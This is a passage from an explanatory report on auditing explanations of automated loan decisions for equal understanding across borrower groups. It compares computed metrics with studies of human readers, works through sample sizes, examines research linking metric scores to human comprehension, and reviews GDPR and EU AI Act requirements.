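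2. Some real and simulated readers answer without the notice. If the simulated readers do much better than the real ones, they are relying on knowledge that real readers lack.
3. The evaluator compares the wrong answers and the variation within each group, as well as the averages.
4. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable error in advance, based on the smallest gap that would lead the lender to change its notice.

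The last check is expensive. Suppose the simulated difference in gains must be within 5 points of the real one. Even if the two estimates matched exactly, the human estimate would need a margin of error of no more than 5 points. With the pass rates from the earlier example, that requires:

n = 0.8975 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,380 people per cell

That is more than 5,500 people for one pair of notices, over four times as many as in the experiment the simulation was meant to replace. Recruiting that many people makes sense only if the evaluator can use the simulation for many other notices.

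Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that could support such reuse. The lender would first define every notice it might send, for example by combining different reasons, lengths and formats. It would then test a random sample of them with people, using half of the results to find the best prompt and the other half to measure the simulation's accuracy. This gives a valid estimate of accuracy for the whole set, even if the model saw some of the notices in training, but the estimate doesn't extend to notices outside the set.

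Validating a simulation with one model doesn't validate it for others. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models differed in how strongly demographic details affected their answers, and concluded that researchers must check each model and hypothesis against human data. A lender that had validated a simulation for first-time and experienced borrowers would need new human data before using it for blind and sighted borrowers or switching to a newer model.

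## Trade-offs between computed audits and evaluation with people

A lender with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on computed audits and how much on testing its notices with applicants. The two approaches differ in these respects:

| | Computed audit | Evaluation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once the lender has the data and code | Payments to participants, recruitment and staff time |
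| Speed | Hours or days, and quick to rerun after each update | Usually weeks or months |
| Repeatability | Same data, code and settings give the same scores | Results vary with the sample, the task and the wording |
| Coverage of groups | Every group labelled in the data, though small ones give unreliable figures | Only the groups that researchers manage to recruit |
| Realism | Real cases, but no readers | From simplified tasks with volunteers to real applicants |
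| Resistance to gaming | A lender can tune its explanations to the metric | A lender can write the notice around the test questions or recruit confident readers |
| What a pass entitles the lender to say | "Notices to both groups score about equally on this metric" | "Readers like these, from both groups, understood this notice about equally well" |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of computed metrics, makes the usual argument that they are objective and quantitative and save time and money. It adds that evaluation by people is prone to confirmation bias, especially when those people developed the system. But a computed audit is repeatable only if auditors make the same choices. In the early audits, SHAP looked perfectly fair or unusually unfair depending on the definition of fidelity.

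Studies with people are even harder to compare. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) describes contradictory findings within and between such studies, and attributes them partly to small differences in procedure and to studies neglecting the setting. It proposes using computed checks to evaluate the method that generates an explanation, and user studies to evaluate how a system presents it.

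This division suits the loan notice, because applicants can't tell whether the model used the listed reasons and no metric shows whether they understand the wording. Suppose that, as in the earlier audit example, 95% of explanations for group A and 80% of those for group B agree with the model's decision, and that 80% of readers in each group understand their notice. A comprehension test alone would find no gap, but if accuracy and understanding are unrelated, 76% of group A and only 64% of group B understand a notice that agrees with the decision.

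Counterfactual methods still need evaluation with people. Sokol and Vogt suggest that computed checks are enough because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people, but Xuan and colleagues' participants often misjudged what information a counterfactual had given them. Even if people understood counterfactuals well on average, that would not show that two groups understand them equally well.

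Gaming is a further reason not to rely on one method, since a dishonest lender can produce explanations that mislead auditors.

### Whether computed scores predict human results

If a metric reliably predicted understanding, the lender could calculate it and skip most of the testing. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* how a convenient test can lead evaluators to choose the wrong explanation. In their study, a simulated AI system judged whether the fat content of a photographed meal exceeded a given percentage, and explained its judgement with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

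In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other participants judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations to help them. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds:

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
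| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake, with ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

The proxy task showed no difference in performance between the explanations. In the real task, people preferred the ingredient lists, even though the lists made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

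Both tasks involved people, so the experiment didn't test computed metrics. It still gives reason to doubt them, because a score calculated without readers is even further from real use than a simplified task.

Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that speaking made people pay more attention to the explanations. The 11 were mostly graduate students, which might also explain the difference. The health workers in the jaundice study also thought aloud, so they may have examined the displays more closely than they would on a home visit.

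More recent studies compare computed scores directly with people's responses. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) examined eight variants of Shapley values. These methods calculate a feature's contribution by representing what the model would do without it, and the variants differ in what they substitute for the feature. One uses zero, for example, while others draw values from other cases. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and suspicious transactions. All the explanations used the same display, so only their content differed.

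Two of the variants that did best on computed metrics were among the most confusing to reviewers. The zero variant scored best on a deletion test of faithfulness, which measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed. But the odds that a reviewer called its explanations clear were 43% below average. A variant that compares each case with others that received a particular result produced the sparsest explanations, but its odds of a "clear" rating were 32% below average.

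Across all the reviews, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because three of the variants raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49–58% over no explanation without detectably improving the accuracy of decisions. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the variant with the best accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct decision runs from about 20% lower than with no explanation to about 70% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible.

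In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the accuracy of explanations instead of estimating it. They showed 200 people charts of invented measurements over time, highlighting the part that supposedly determined a simulated AI's answer. Depending on the participant's group, the highlighting overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new charts, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

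| Correctness of the explanation | Average prediction accuracy | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy fell by 8 points when the share of correct explanations dropped from 85% to 70%, but by only 2 points when it dropped from 70% to 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which further errors make little difference. A simpler interpretation is that people with 70% correct explanations were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. The results are also compatible with a steady decline from 100% to 70%, since the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

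The same gap in explanation quality can affect understanding a lot or hardly at all, depending on where it falls on the quality scale, so an auditor who finds that explanations for group B are 15 points less correct can't infer how much understanding its members lose. Perfect explanations didn't guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who received them, 28 got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right.

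Self-reports would not have supplied the missing information. In the group whose explanations were 55% correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. These self-ratings were related to prediction accuracy mainly when explanations were fully correct, so they were least informative about the people who received the worst explanations.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Only the trust score, which measures whether the altered case resembles others with the new outcome, correlated significantly with overall ratings. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings.

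Other correlations changed direction between topics. For mushrooms, several metrics for the number or size of changes were negatively correlated with ratings, while for obesity most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. However, 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, so unless they reversed the scale before the analysis, the negative correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

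Combinations of metrics usually predicted ratings worse than the average rating did. This is weak evidence against combining metrics, because each subject had only 25 to 30 explanations, too few to reliably fit a model with seven metrics. The study could also detect only large correlations, and it measured opinions of the explanations rather than comprehension.

Some metrics may come closer to measuring usefulness than sparsity or stability do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by how well they help a second model predict the first one's outputs, and cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of usefulness. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that a language model used as the second model can bypass the explanation.

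*Position* (2026) recommends treating the value of properties such as stability and sparsity as a hypothesis, and validating each metric against human performance on a specific task before using it as a stand-in. A comparison between groups needs an extra check. If m is the notice's score and u is the share of group g who understand it, a simple version of the relationship is:

u = a_g + b_g × m

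Equal scores guarantee equal understanding only if the relationship between scores and understanding is the same in both groups. Shortening a notice might raise understanding by 10 points in a group that knows the remaining terms but by only 2 points in a group that doesn't. None of these studies estimated the relationship separately for different groups of readers, so they provide no evidence that explanations with equal quality scores work equally well for each group.

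### Testing 24 groups

Computed audits have a clearer advantage when there are many groups. Two genders, four ethnic groups and three levels of education make 24 combinations, or cells. At the earlier figure of 313 people per cell for each notice, testing an old and a new notice would require 313 × 24 × 2, or about 15,000 people.

Even this is too few for a study that compares every cell with every other. There are 276 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about 14 would appear to differ even if none did. The strictest common correction for this would raise the total to about 40,000.

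Separate tests for gender, ethnicity and education would be much cheaper, but they could miss that some groups understand a notice less well than others. Suppose 80% of white men and Black women understand it, compared with 60% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 70% for men, women, Black people and white people. Popoola and Sheppard cite a real example from facial recognition, where Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates up to 34 points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

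Recruiting participants may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. Liedeker and colleagues paid £2.75 for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, 15,000 people would cost about £41,000 before platform fees and staff time, which a large bank could afford. The basic two-group experiment, with about 1,250 people, would cost about £3,400. Finding 626 people for the smallest cell would be harder, especially if its members rarely join online panels.

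A computed audit reuses decisions that the lender has already made, but its estimates for small groups are also unreliable. Suppose the smallest ethnic group accounts for 100 of 1,000 decisions, spread evenly over six combinations of gender and education. Each combination then has about 17 decisions, so a fidelity rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The lender can reduce this margin with little effort by waiting for more decisions to accumulate. But if it has no record of applicants' ethnicity or education, it can't divide them into these groups.

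A lender can reduce the number of readers it needs by choosing priority groups with the affected community. A panel of borrowers might select four of the 24 cells, which would reduce the study to about 2,500 people. The choice would depend on who was on the panel, so the lender should also consider complaints, interviews and computed gaps in quality.

Another is to pool information across cells. Popoola and Sheppard describe a metric of their own that does this for the stability of explanations. Applied to a comprehension test, the formula would be:

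Pooled rate = α × cell's rate + (1 − α) × average rate, where α = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of readers in the cell and λ determines how strongly the formula pulls small cells towards the average. Suppose 8 of 20 readers in a cell understand the notice, the average is 70% and λ is 20. The pooled rate is 55% instead of 40%. With 200 readers and the same 40% result, the pooled rate would be about 43%.

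Pooling rates across groups prevents a few unlucky answers from making a small group look badly served, but it can also make a group that is badly served look better served than it is. The lender should publish the original rates and sample sizes alongside the pooled rates, and treat a low rate in a small group as a reason to recruit more people from it.

Testing in stages avoids some of this problem. The lender could first give the new notice to 50 people in each cell, or 1,200 in total, and then run the full comparison with new participants in the four cells that did worst. The two stages together would need about 3,700 people. Suppose the true rate of understanding is 70% in every cell except one. If the rate in that cell is 50%, the first stage would select it about 97% of the time, but if the rate is 60%, only about two-thirds of the time.

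The second stage needs new participants because some cells will have done badly in the first by chance. It can also be sequential, meaning that researchers analyse the results at planned points and stop early if the gap is already clear. They have to apply a stricter standard at each point, because checking five times at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm about 14% of the time.

### The six-step workflow

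Popoola and Sheppard combine computed tests and research with people in a six-step workflow. For the loan notice, it would look like this:

1. Compare approval rates and errors between groups, to find out whether the decisions themselves are unequal.
2. Generate feature attributions for all applicants, and compare their content and quality between groups.
3. Change only the protected attribute in each applicant's record and see whether the explanation changes.
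4. Compare the average cost of recourse.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on later data, in case a change in the economy has made explanations worse for some groups.
6. Ask people from the affected groups to identify the main reason for the decision, say how they would contest it and rate its fairness.

Popoola and Sheppard consider steps 1 to 4 the minimum for any system because auditors can automate them. They recommend step 5, which requires data over time, and step 6 for high-stakes decisions under regulatory scrutiny.

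This minimum is hard to reconcile with their own account of fairness. They acknowledge that steps 1 to 4 cannot detect unequal understanding, so a system could meet the minimum and still completely fail their requirement of epistemic accessibility. The steps are also not fully automatic, because someone has to decide which applicants count as similar and how to measure the cost of recourse.

Lending would usually count as high-stakes, so the loan notice would probably go through all six steps. The difficulty is with decisions an organisation considers minor. The Austrian phone contract was a small matter, but the customer was still entitled to a usable explanation.

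The order of the steps is also a problem, because recipients take part only after auditors have chosen the groups, the metrics and usually the form of the explanation. Step 6 can reveal that people misunderstand the notice, but by then the notice may be hard to change.

An alternative would begin with people on a small scale:

1. Show sample notices to six people from each main group, and ask what the notice means and what they would do next. The lender should check these samples carefully first, so that it doesn't ask people to interpret false reasons.
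2. Agree with affected people on the groups to compare, the tasks that readers must be able to do and the largest acceptable gap.
3. Run the computed tests, and correct inaccurate or unstable explanations.
4. Test the revised notice with enough people to compare the groups.
5. Repeat the computed tests after every model update, and the comprehension test when the wording, the typical reasons or the applicants change.

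The first step would take 12 interviews. A misreading that affects a quarter of group B has an 82% chance of appearing at least once in six interviews. The interviews might be enough for a system that recommends films, but for loans the lender would need the full comparison in step 4.

Most routine checks would still be computed tests. A lender can't run a new experiment with people every time it updates its model, but it can check overnight whether explanations have become less accurate for one group. If the wording of the notice hasn't changed, an earlier comprehension test is still useful evidence of how people read it.

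### What the law requires

European law requires organisations to give people intelligible information but does not specify how to measure intelligibility. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires information about the use of people's data to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Article 15 gives people access to information about automated decisions. Where the law permits fully automated decisions with significant effects, Article 22 generally entitles people to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

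The words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, and legal scholars long disagreed about whether such a right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the phone contract, the Court of Justice held that Article 15 provides a right to an explanation.

Before that ruling, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether common explanations met the GDPR's requirements. The experts considered a fictional bank's automated credit decisions, with explanations that included SHAP scores and contrasting cases. The researchers collected nine questionnaires and conducted six interviews.

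The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views of compliance were closely tied to whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, which is similar to the idea of equal function. But with so few participants, the study can't show what lawyers in general think. It also recorded experts' opinions of what applicants need but did not test whether applicants could use the explanations.

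The EU's AI Act adds a more specific right to ask for clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, when they are involved in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A lender would owe the explanation even if it had bought the model, and the model's developer would have to supply the information needed to write the explanation.

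It is not entirely clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the EU adopted amendments that postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender might argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

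None of these provisions expressly requires an organisation to test its explanations with recipients. They also don't set a minimum share of people who must understand an explanation or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. State and colleagues quote guidance from EU data protection regulators in which a lender tells applicants that it regularly tests its credit-scoring methods to keep them fair, effective and unbiased. That testing covers the scoring, not whether applicants understand the explanation.

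A comprehension test could be useful evidence in a dispute, because whether a notice is intelligible depends on its readers. If a first-time borrower complained that she couldn't understand her refusal, a lender that had tested the notice could show how many first-time borrowers identified the reason and knew how to challenge it. A computed audit could show that the notice matched the model, but not whether borrowers understood it.
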